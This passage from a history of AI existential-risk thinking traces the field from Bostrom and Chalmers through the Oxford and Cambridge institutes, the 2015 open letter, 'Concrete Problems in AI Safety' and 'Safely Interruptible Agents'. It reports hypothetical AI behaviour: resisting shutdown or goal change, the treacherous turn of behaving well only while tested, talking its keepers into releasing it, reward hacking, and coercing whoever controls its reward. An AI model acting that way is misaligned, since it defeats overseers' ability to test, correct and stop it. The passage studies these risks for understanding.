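It would therefore be worth waiting up to 10 million years to gain the one percentage point. The number of people alive each year doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. The enormous population figures matter only when someone compares reducing existential risk with another cause, such as curing a disease.

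The 10-million-year figure depends on the danger passing. If humanity instead faced a one-in-five chance of extinction every century, forever, people who survived this century could expect only about 400 more years on average, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth about four years of delay. In 2002, Bostrom thought humanity was approaching a critical phase, after which its prospects might be much safer.

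The argument also assumes that failing to create happy people is a loss comparable to harming existing ones. Many philosophers reject this, and Bostrom considered what would follow if they are right. The loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for each of the roughly six billion people alive at the time. He put this in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but no longer overriding. People already alive would also have a reason to want new technology soon, even at some risk, if it might greatly extend their lives.

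The argument changed how people were meant to respond to the danger. *Erewhon* and *The Terminator* were meant to make people afraid of machines, while *Astronomical Waste* was meant to make readers compare quantities and ask where their money or time would do the most good. The paper hardly mentions AI, but it gave wealthy people who approached charity in this way a reason to fund work on AI risk.

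### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

None of this showed that superintelligent machines were possible. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher already well known for his work on consciousness, took up that question in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

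1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will follow. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also made each premise conditional on there being no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

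He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone to avoid a dispute over whether a computer could really think or be conscious. A machine that acts with superhuman intelligence will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

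The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers pointed out that human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately would not make the copy more intelligent than the original either. But programmers can usually improve software and learning methods, so an AI built with them should soon have a more intelligent successor.

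The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers identified the assumption that Good had left unstated and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, capability levels off about 21 percent above where it started, and there is no explosion.

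Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubted that they would prevent an explosion. He argued that small differences in ability among people already lead to large differences in what they design. This gives his view some support but is far from proving it, since it compares human designers with each other and not with their successors. He also warned that a machine might improve rapidly at programming without becoming wiser or getting better at everything else.

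If anything prevented an explosion, he thought it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not attempt one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. Vinge had said much the same in 1993.

The argument's format mattered as much as its conclusion. Chalmers explained that setting out premises lets an opponent see exactly what he must deny and the consequences of denying it. Anyone who disliked talk of the singularity, the popular name for the intelligence explosion, now had to say which step was wrong.

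### Goals and power

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a superintelligent machine might not want what people want, and so might not be harmless. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of making paperclips, an example Bostrom had made famous.

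His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them with more metal, energy and computing power. It can make none if somebody switches it off, and fewer if somebody changes its goal, so it has reasons to prevent both. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to prove theorems, and neither machine needs to desire power for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008.

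These two claims and Chalmers's conclusion complete the argument: superintelligence is likely to come eventually, nothing guarantees that it will have good goals, and many ordinary goals would lead it to compete with people for resources and control. Chalmers noted that its values need not conflict with human ones for it to be dangerous. He did not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful machine valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence.

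Much of this came from outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, had helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on safe AI. He had written at length, mostly online, about how a machine might acquire and keep good values. Chalmers wrote that an invitation to the institute's 2009 summit in New York had spurred him to think further about the subject. He did not claim that his main themes were new, and one of his aims was to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. This comes close to venue shopping, although Chalmers was lending his standing to an idea rather than trying to escape a defeat elsewhere.

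### From the Oxford institute to *Superintelligence*

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom had met Martin and heard of his plans, and he made his case to the university's development office, the journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, initially for three years.

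The institute was not founded to work on AI risk. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had only three salaried researchers besides its director. They felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarly, and outside faculty members sat on their hiring panels. They also did some research on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Academia, as a venue, was therefore shaping work on AI risk before it had fully accepted the subject.

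In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Both covered AI as one topic among several. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference and contributed a chapter on AI to the book, alongside chapters by specialists on asteroids and nuclear war. Readers who took those dangers seriously now found AI risk in the same volume.

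Chalmers's article attracted a different group. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses, and Chalmers's 2012 reply acknowledges 26 contributions. In *The singularity*, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield (2012) offered what she called "reality checks" on his philosophical arguments. Few of the earlier warnings had received such a long and orderly discussion in an academic journal.

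In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Like the Oxford institute, it covered several dangers, including engineered diseases and extreme climate change. Rees had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and his involvement made the subject harder to dismiss as a hobby of futurists.

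At Oxford, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. Sandberg writes that the chapter on AI got "out of hand" and became a book of its own. Participants at the institute's first conference devoted to AI, in January 2011, received an early manuscript. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was one of the speakers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's position before an intelligence explosion to that of "small children playing with a bomb". Most of the book, however, carefully surveys how a machine might become superintelligent and how people might control it. Bostrom divided the controls into limits on what the machine can do, such as cutting off its access to the outside world, and attempts to shape its goals. He doubted that limits would hold for long against a machine much cleverer than the people guarding it.

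He also described a problem with testing, which he called the treacherous turn. A machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. They could therefore infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it was strong enough to resist. A longer trial, which should reveal an ordinary engineering fault, might not reveal this danger.

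The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. The danger now had a policy image that serious people could repeat without mentioning robots. They could describe it as the problem of controlling a very capable machine that might pursue the wrong goal.

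### Why philosophers could take it up first

Philosophers routinely reason from cases that nobody can build or test. They ask what a person should do about a runaway trolley, or whether a brain in a vat could know anything, and expect critics to answer the argument rather than object that the case isn't real. Chalmers could therefore stipulate a machine of superhuman intelligence and study the consequences, even though computer scientists in 2010 had no such machine to experiment on.

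The work was also cheap. One interested donor could pay for a few salaries and an office without first convincing a government research council. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. A philosopher who speculated about superintelligence risked little except his own reputation, whereas AI researchers needed far more money, from funders who had already punished the field for overpromising.

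Philosophy's rules allowed work on the issue, but most philosophers continued with other work. Chalmers complained that academic philosophers, like everyone else, had neglected the issue, and he suspected that its speculative flavour was to blame. The main venues were small institutes with outside money and a special issue of one journal.

### Objections

Because the argument attracted little interest, it also had few critics. As late as 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, found hardly any scholarly papers that developed a systematic case against it, although criticism in newspapers and on social media was common. In its lack of critics, the period resembled one of Baumgartner and Jones's waves of enthusiasm.

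*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) was one of the exceptions. Vincent Müller knew the argument as an insider, since he had been largely responsible for the success of the Oxford institute's conferences on AI. He and Michael Cannon reduced the case for existential risk to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought each premise was true on some reading of "intelligence", but not on the same one.

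Müller and Cannon argued that the first premise needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but endangers nobody, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that its electricity supply and its opponent's state of mind also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon saw no good reason why a machine that could realise this would be unable to ask whether winning at chess is worth killing people for.

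The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could certainly ask the question, but would use its existing goal to answer it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and by that standard, changing its goal would usually be a mistake. Häggström allowed for odd exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal. Otherwise, a more intelligent machine would only see more clearly that it should keep its goal.

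Häggström's reply seems to meet the charge of ambiguity, because all the reasoning he describes is instrumental. But he makes two assumptions. One is that no moral truths would motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind, whatever its goals, and Häggström left that question open. Chalmers had already traced it to the disagreement between David Hume, who held that reason cannot choose a person's ultimate ends, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

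The other assumption is that the machine has a definite final goal. Häggström conceded that people may not have one, which would explain why they change direction so often. Chalmers noted that many discussions of AI assume a design that separates goals from reasoning, and that not every AI has to be built that way. A machine without that separation might revise its goals much as people do, which could make it more reasonable or just harder to predict.

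In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022) complained that writers defend the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, then slide into the much stronger claim that it probably will. Engineers do not pick goals at random, so the first claim gives little support to the second. Instrumental convergence narrows the gap, since it implies that many harmless-looking goals are dangerous too. A defender can also argue from expected value that even a small chance is enough to justify concern, but that argument is most convincing to people who already accept the ethics of *Astronomical Waste*. Everyone else has reason to ask for evidence about the machines engineers actually build, which philosophers were poorly placed to supply.

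The ecologist Salvador Pueyo objected to this image of the danger in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He pointed out that writers on the subject treated the danger as a technical problem of matching a machine's goals to its programmer's, and took the surrounding economy for granted. He imagined superintelligent systems that serve competing firms exactly as intended. He argued that if competition rewards whichever firm grows fastest, the result could be disastrous for most people and eventually for the firms' owners. His scenario rests on strong assumptions about markets, but he was right that the paperclip story includes little about who builds the machine or why.

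### What the venue could not do

Philosophers could describe what a safe machine would need, but they could tell engineers little about how to build one. Chalmers suggested keeping early systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before letting them out. He then explained why this would eventually fail. A machine is useful only if information gets out, and a superintelligent one could use that information to persuade its keepers to release it. The Oxford institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, but they were too few to make up a research field.

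The institutes also had no authority over anyone building AI, so as an expert venue the universities could only make the subject respectable. Bostrom had called in 2002 for international action on existential risks, and for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Nobody at Oxford or Cambridge could make a company or a government do these things. Their influence depended on persuading people who had that power, and *Superintelligence* reached some of them.

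Even their respectability was less secure than it looked. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on April 16, 2024, after 19 years. In its final statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The university had stopped it from hiring in late 2020 and had also frozen its fundraising. Ough reports that every former staff member he spoke to believed these measures were meant to stifle their work. The university gave him only the vague statement it had already released, so the faculty's side is much less well known.

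The institute was partly to blame. A former colleague wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt it, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for neglecting relations with the university. The institute's staff had grievances too, and joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account.

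The quarrels reflected an underlying disagreement about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. The institute had also outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. In its early years, when money was short, it had written the kind of papers the faculty recognised, but it had less need to as donors gave more and attached fewer conditions.

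But donors could not appoint anyone at Oxford. When the institute asked its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, the request was poorly received. Support from a few rich donors had brought AI risk into the university, but it could not keep the institute there. By then the subject no longer depended on the institute, because companies and governments had begun to employ their own staff to work on the danger.

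## 2009 to 2017: machine-learning researchers take it up as an engineering problem

While philosophers were developing the argument, most people who built AI systems paid it little attention. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of their professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 he commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future, and its members came away sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale.

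In January 2015, Horvitz and at least seven other members of that panel signed an open letter calling for research to make AI systems do what people want. Within days, Elon Musk promised $10 million for such research. Surveys suggest that most researchers still thought a catastrophe unlikely, but many now thought the danger worth working on.

### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members. After months of email and phone calls, most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of altering genes. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote that they liked the symbolism but that the situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, because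 their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

One of the panel's three groups discussed the fear of losing control of AI. Its members associated this fear with novels and films, and complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on extreme outcomes. They doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. They suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer-term problems. The other two groups discussed some of those problems, including privacy, criminals who might use AI in computer viruses, and who should pay when an automated system makes a costly mistake.

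This resembles the way specialists defend a policy monopoly. But the panel's members also had good reasons for doubt, since robots in 2009 still had very poor vision, and they took the worry more seriously than Arthur Samuel had in 1960. They wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

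In 2014 Horvitz also helped launch a study at Stanford University that is meant to run for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the study to the AAAI panel and listed the possible loss of control to superintelligent machines among its topics.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute was a new charity in Boston, run by volunteers under the physicist Max Tegmark. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a long weekend with economists, lawyers, and the philosophers and futurists who had been warning about AI. The programme, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists both chairs of the AAAI panel and the three founders of DeepMind among the scientific organisers. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants needed permission to repeat what others had said.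 These rules probably helped, because researchers could discuss superintelligence without being named in newspaper stories illustrated with the Terminator.

Most of the programme dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One session, on the Sunday afternoon, was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Nick Bostrom and Musk spoke at it, and the panellists included Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of an intelligence explosion for years with little response from AI researchers.

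Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, also spoke. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), he recalled that in 2009 the panel saw no great urgency and felt that the warnings came from outside the field and were too alarmist. He wrote that five years later "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds.

He added that they did not agree on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban the worst ones. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, Selman thought, but restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, which he noted would give the field many interesting research problems. Because Selman's proposal meant more research, it was much easier for a scientific community to accept than Bill Joy's call in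 2000 for scientists to give up lines of work.

### "Robust and beneficial"

The letter came out a week after the conference. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement dated 11 January from CSER, the Cambridge risk centre, reported over 70 signatures. By the time AAAI's magazine (2015) printed the letter, nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) is mostly about what AI could do for humanity, such as ending disease and poverty. It does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence". Its signers called for research on how to enjoy these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and for AI systems that "do what we want them to do". Norbert Wiener had asked for much the same in *Science* in 1960, but he also wrote about rebellious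 slaves and lost wars in making the request.

The prominent signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. Stephen Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed. Hardly anyone in AI could object to the wording, so readers could infer little about a signer's beliefs from the signature. Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel who ran a research institute in Seattle, signed the letter and in 2016 published an article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

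The more contentious material was in a research agenda that accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set it out in an article of the same title. Stuart Russell, its first author, is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The agenda began with short-term problems, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and privacy, and then divided the technical work into four parts:

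- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, according to its formal specification.
- Validity asks whether they specified the right system in the first place.
- Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

One example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can earn the most credit by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The designer should have specified a clean floor as the goal.

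The long-term half of the agenda used the same four headings, which made controlling a superintelligent machine look like a harder version of work that computer scientists already did. Russell and colleagues left superintelligence itself to the very end, where they argued that a modest investment was justified if the chance of building such a machine was more than negligible, as with home insurance. This is a small version of Bostrom's expected-value argument that does not depend on there being trillions of future people.

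The agenda also quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but an ellipsis between the two omits the panel's scepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel's report thus became a precedent for work on a danger that the panel had largely discounted. The agenda ends by rejecting the label "anti-AI", which some people had evidently applied to it.

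### The grants

Musk announced his donation on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, according to *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). The Future of Life Institute invited applications and reported that March that it had received about 300, for a total of about $100 million (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

In July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over up to three years, an average of just under $200,000 each. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes several of the projects. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, would study how a learning system can recognise a situation it was not prepared for. Manuela Veloso, a former president, would work on robots that explain their decisions. Both had sat on the 2009 panel.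 Other grants went to research on jobs and autonomous weapons, and to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Oxford and Cambridge risk institutes shared a £1 million grant (Oxford University, 2015).

Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy added the remaining $1,186,000 and published an account of the process. Its staff believed these were the first grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on the subject, but they found the timetable rushed. Reviewers had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included relatively little deep learning, the part of the field that was advancing fastest.

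### Concrete problems

Deep-learning researchers soon produced their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They worked at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, a research company founded six months earlier. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications, and one of the grants supported his co-author Paul Christiano.

The paper is about accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has some objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They mentioned superintelligent machines only to set them aside, because they thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their main example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour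 to earn more of a numerical reward. The robot illustrates five problems:

1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess. The designer could penalise breaking vases, but an office contains countless other things to damage. Penalising every change to the room does not work either, since the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything.
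2. **Reward hacking.** If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can shut its eyes. If it earns reward for using cleaning supplies, which normally go with a clean office, it can pour bleach down the drain.
3. **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Its owner could judge each case correctly but has no time to check them all, so the robot has to learn from a few careful judgements and many cheap, imperfect signals.
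4. **Safe exploration.** A learning robot has to try things. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. **Distributional shift.** The robot learns to clean a factory and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. Speech-recognition systems of the time made a similar error when they met noisy recordings, because they transcribed them badly and reported high confidence.

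For each problem, Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a graduate student could begin at once. To study side effects, for instance, a researcher could have a program move a block across a simulated room full of vases, rearrange the vases on every attempt, and test whether the program learns to avoid them without being told to.

The paper discusses neither human extinction nor machine consciousness. A reader can accept all of it without a view on how intelligent machines will become or on the value of future generations. Yet it restates much of the philosophers' argument in technical language. In discussing reward hacking, the researchers warned that if a person controls a robot's reward, the robot has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it. They suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a machine trying to cheat, but conceded that a sufficiently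 capable machine might notice and avoid them, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The new image defined an accident by comparing a system's behaviour with its designer's intentions. This had the drawback of directing attention to the design and away from the firm or agency that decides to use the system. Salvador Pueyo made a related complaint about the paperclip story. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three of the five problems, matched each with a real case, and looked for difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

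### A robot that does not learn to avoid its off switch

Philosophers had argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute expressed part of this claim mathematically in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper begins with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. On a simple calculation, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outdoor work done first. If it could disable the switch, it might learn to do that instead.

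"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, separate from the task. It defines a robot as safely interruptible if, however often people have stopped it, it still learns to act as though nobody will stop it again.

Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods both estimate the long-run value of each action. After every step, they update the estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted value for what comes next:

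- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action: reward + γ × max Q(next situation, any action).
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot *actually takes*: reward + γ × Q(next situation, action taken).

Here Q is the current estimate and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimates, so the robot learns to assign low values to places where people interrupt it. Q-learning ignores the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but that a small change to Sarsa's update rule makes it so.

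The proofs need strong conditions. The robot's world must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and the robot must try every action in every situation infinitely often. Constant interruptions would prevent that, so the switch must sometimes fail. The chance that it works can approach certainty, but only gradually. Under one schedule in the paper, that chance is 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps, so after a million steps the switch would still fail about 7 percent of the time. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and it assumes that the designer chose the right reward.

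Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent far more capable than any real one, though with a weaker guarantee and only in worlds without chance events. They offered it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent machine would have to resist shutdown, and it does show that a highly capable agent need not resist. But they did not know whether their approach would work for methods that adjust behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action. Companies now use such methods to train chatbots.

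Newspapers described the work as "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up for groups of learning machines, objected that a switch is easy to install but that it is hard to train a machine not to avoid it. The old image of the rebellious robot still made the story newsworthy, even when the research consisted of convergence proofs.

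### What researchers believed

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21 percent) answered. The main questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

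The combined answers gave such machines a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years. Respondents were fairly hopeful about the consequences, with the median respondent giving a 20 percent chance to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and 5 percent to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. The median respondent also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching that level. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, while 12 percent wanted less.

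These forecasts are uncertain. When the researchers asked some people when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, the 50 percent date moved from 45 years away to 122. The two questions are logically similar, so many respondents cannot have had a settled forecast. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by not mentioning the subject in the invitation. They found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country between those who replied and those who did not, but they could not compare the two groups' opinions.

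The 10 percent figure suggests that the field was still sceptical of an intelligence explosion, as the AAAI panel had been in 2009. But the panel had concluded that researchers should reassure the public, whereas nearly half of the 2016 respondents wanted more work on the risks. The panel gave no numbers, and its 25 senior scientists are not comparable with 352 conference authors, so opinion on the probability may have moved more than this suggests. Still, a change in what researchers thought they should do about a small probability would be enough to explain the letter and the grants.

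*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a follow-up survey from October 2023, in which 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues answered mostly the same questions. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5 percent, even though the forecast date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task had moved earlier, to 2047. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or something similarly bad.

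### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel, is not among the prominent signers of the open letter. In March 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, he said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The remark became the best-known objection of the period. Ng allowed that the problem might arise one day, but he thought it was too remote for anyone to do useful work on it yet.

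*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a good answer to this, because it listed useful work. It also invited the objection that if the cleaning robot's faults are ordinary, companies will fix them anyway to sell the robot, and nobody needs a special field of research. Amodei and colleagues partly agreed, noting that engineers can detect an obviously broken advertising system in testing and lose only some revenue. But they expected the problems to become harder to catch as systems grew more complex and acted on their own for longer. The hardest case is a machine that behaves well *because* it is being tested, and in 2016 nobody had such a machine to study.

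Others continued to call the danger science fiction, as the panel had in 2009. Advocates of safety research responded by dismissing the science-fiction version themselves. When a new *Terminator* film came out in the week of the grants announcement, Tegmark said the trouble with its scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". This protected the researchers' reputations, but it meant conceding that the most familiar version of the fear was foolish, and a scientist who wanted to talk about extinction now had to explain how her view differed from the film.

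This resistance did not stop the work, because AI researchers did not need permission to study side effects. Mockery could discourage a student choosing a thesis topic, but it was a weaker deterrent once famous scientists had signed and grants were available.

### Progress, image or money

Deep learning probably did the most to change researchers' minds. In his Puerto Rico slides, Selman gave the main reason as "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)", after more than fifty years. He also mentioned unprecedented commercial interest and the unexpected success of neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned. The conference's organisers hoped for this change, but Selman had no obvious reason to misreport its cause, and the timing fits. The panel had justified its lack of concern partly by pointing to slow progress, which it could no longer do by 2015.

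But progress alone does not explain why researchers worried about *control*, because the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s had produced little such worry. Those decades lacked a developed argument that a successful machine might be dangerous, and a version of it that an engineer could use. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published six months before the conference, supplied the argument, and the letter, the research agenda and the cleaning robot example put it in a form engineers could use.

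Money looks less important as a cause of the change in opinion because Musk gave his $10 million after the researchers had signed. He said that their agreement had persuaded him, but it was probably not his only reason, since he had already praised Bostrom's book and spoken at the conference. Small sums from committed donors had made the conference possible, including money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

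The grants had more effect on what followed. They gave academics a respectable reason to work on the subject and drew 300 applications in a few weeks. Academics apply for most kinds of funding, however, so that number may overstate their interest. The grants had less influence in deep learning, whose leading researchers increasingly worked for companies that could pay them far more than a $200,000 grant.

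The success of deep learning created the opportunity, and the new image determined who could use it. This is roughly what Baumgartner and Jones would expect, except that almost nobody had to lose. The letter took no authority away from anyone and called for no rule, budget cut or ban, so it was easy to sign. The conferences remained an expert venue.

### Safety at the conferences in 2025 and 2026

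AAAI, whose panel had once proposed telling the public not to worry, gave its 2025 and 2026 conferences a special track on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems' goals match what people want. The other large conferences accept such papers too, but they are hard to count. For example, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the three largest in machine learning, groups alignment and safety with fairness, privacy and effects on society under one heading.

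The conferences have also grown. NeurIPS, where many of Grace's respondents had published, accepted 403 papers in 2015 and 5,290 in 2025. If just 1% of the 2025 papers dealt with AI risk, there would have been more than fifty, exceeding the number of teams that shared the 2015 grants. They would still have been easy to miss among the other 5,200.

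## 2010 to early 2026: the companies building AI become the place where the risk is handled

Nobody had to use the results of the 2016 research on cleaning robots and off switches. A company that trains AI models, however, decides how powerful to make them, what to test them for, who may use them and whether to release them. When a few such companies made AI risk part of their work, the issue reached a decision venue for the first time.

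Each company could make binding choices only about its own models. No law made the companies responsible for the danger, so they could take back their promises. Like the Atomic Energy Commission before 1975, they were promoting a technology while trying to protect the public from it.

### DeepMind's ethics board

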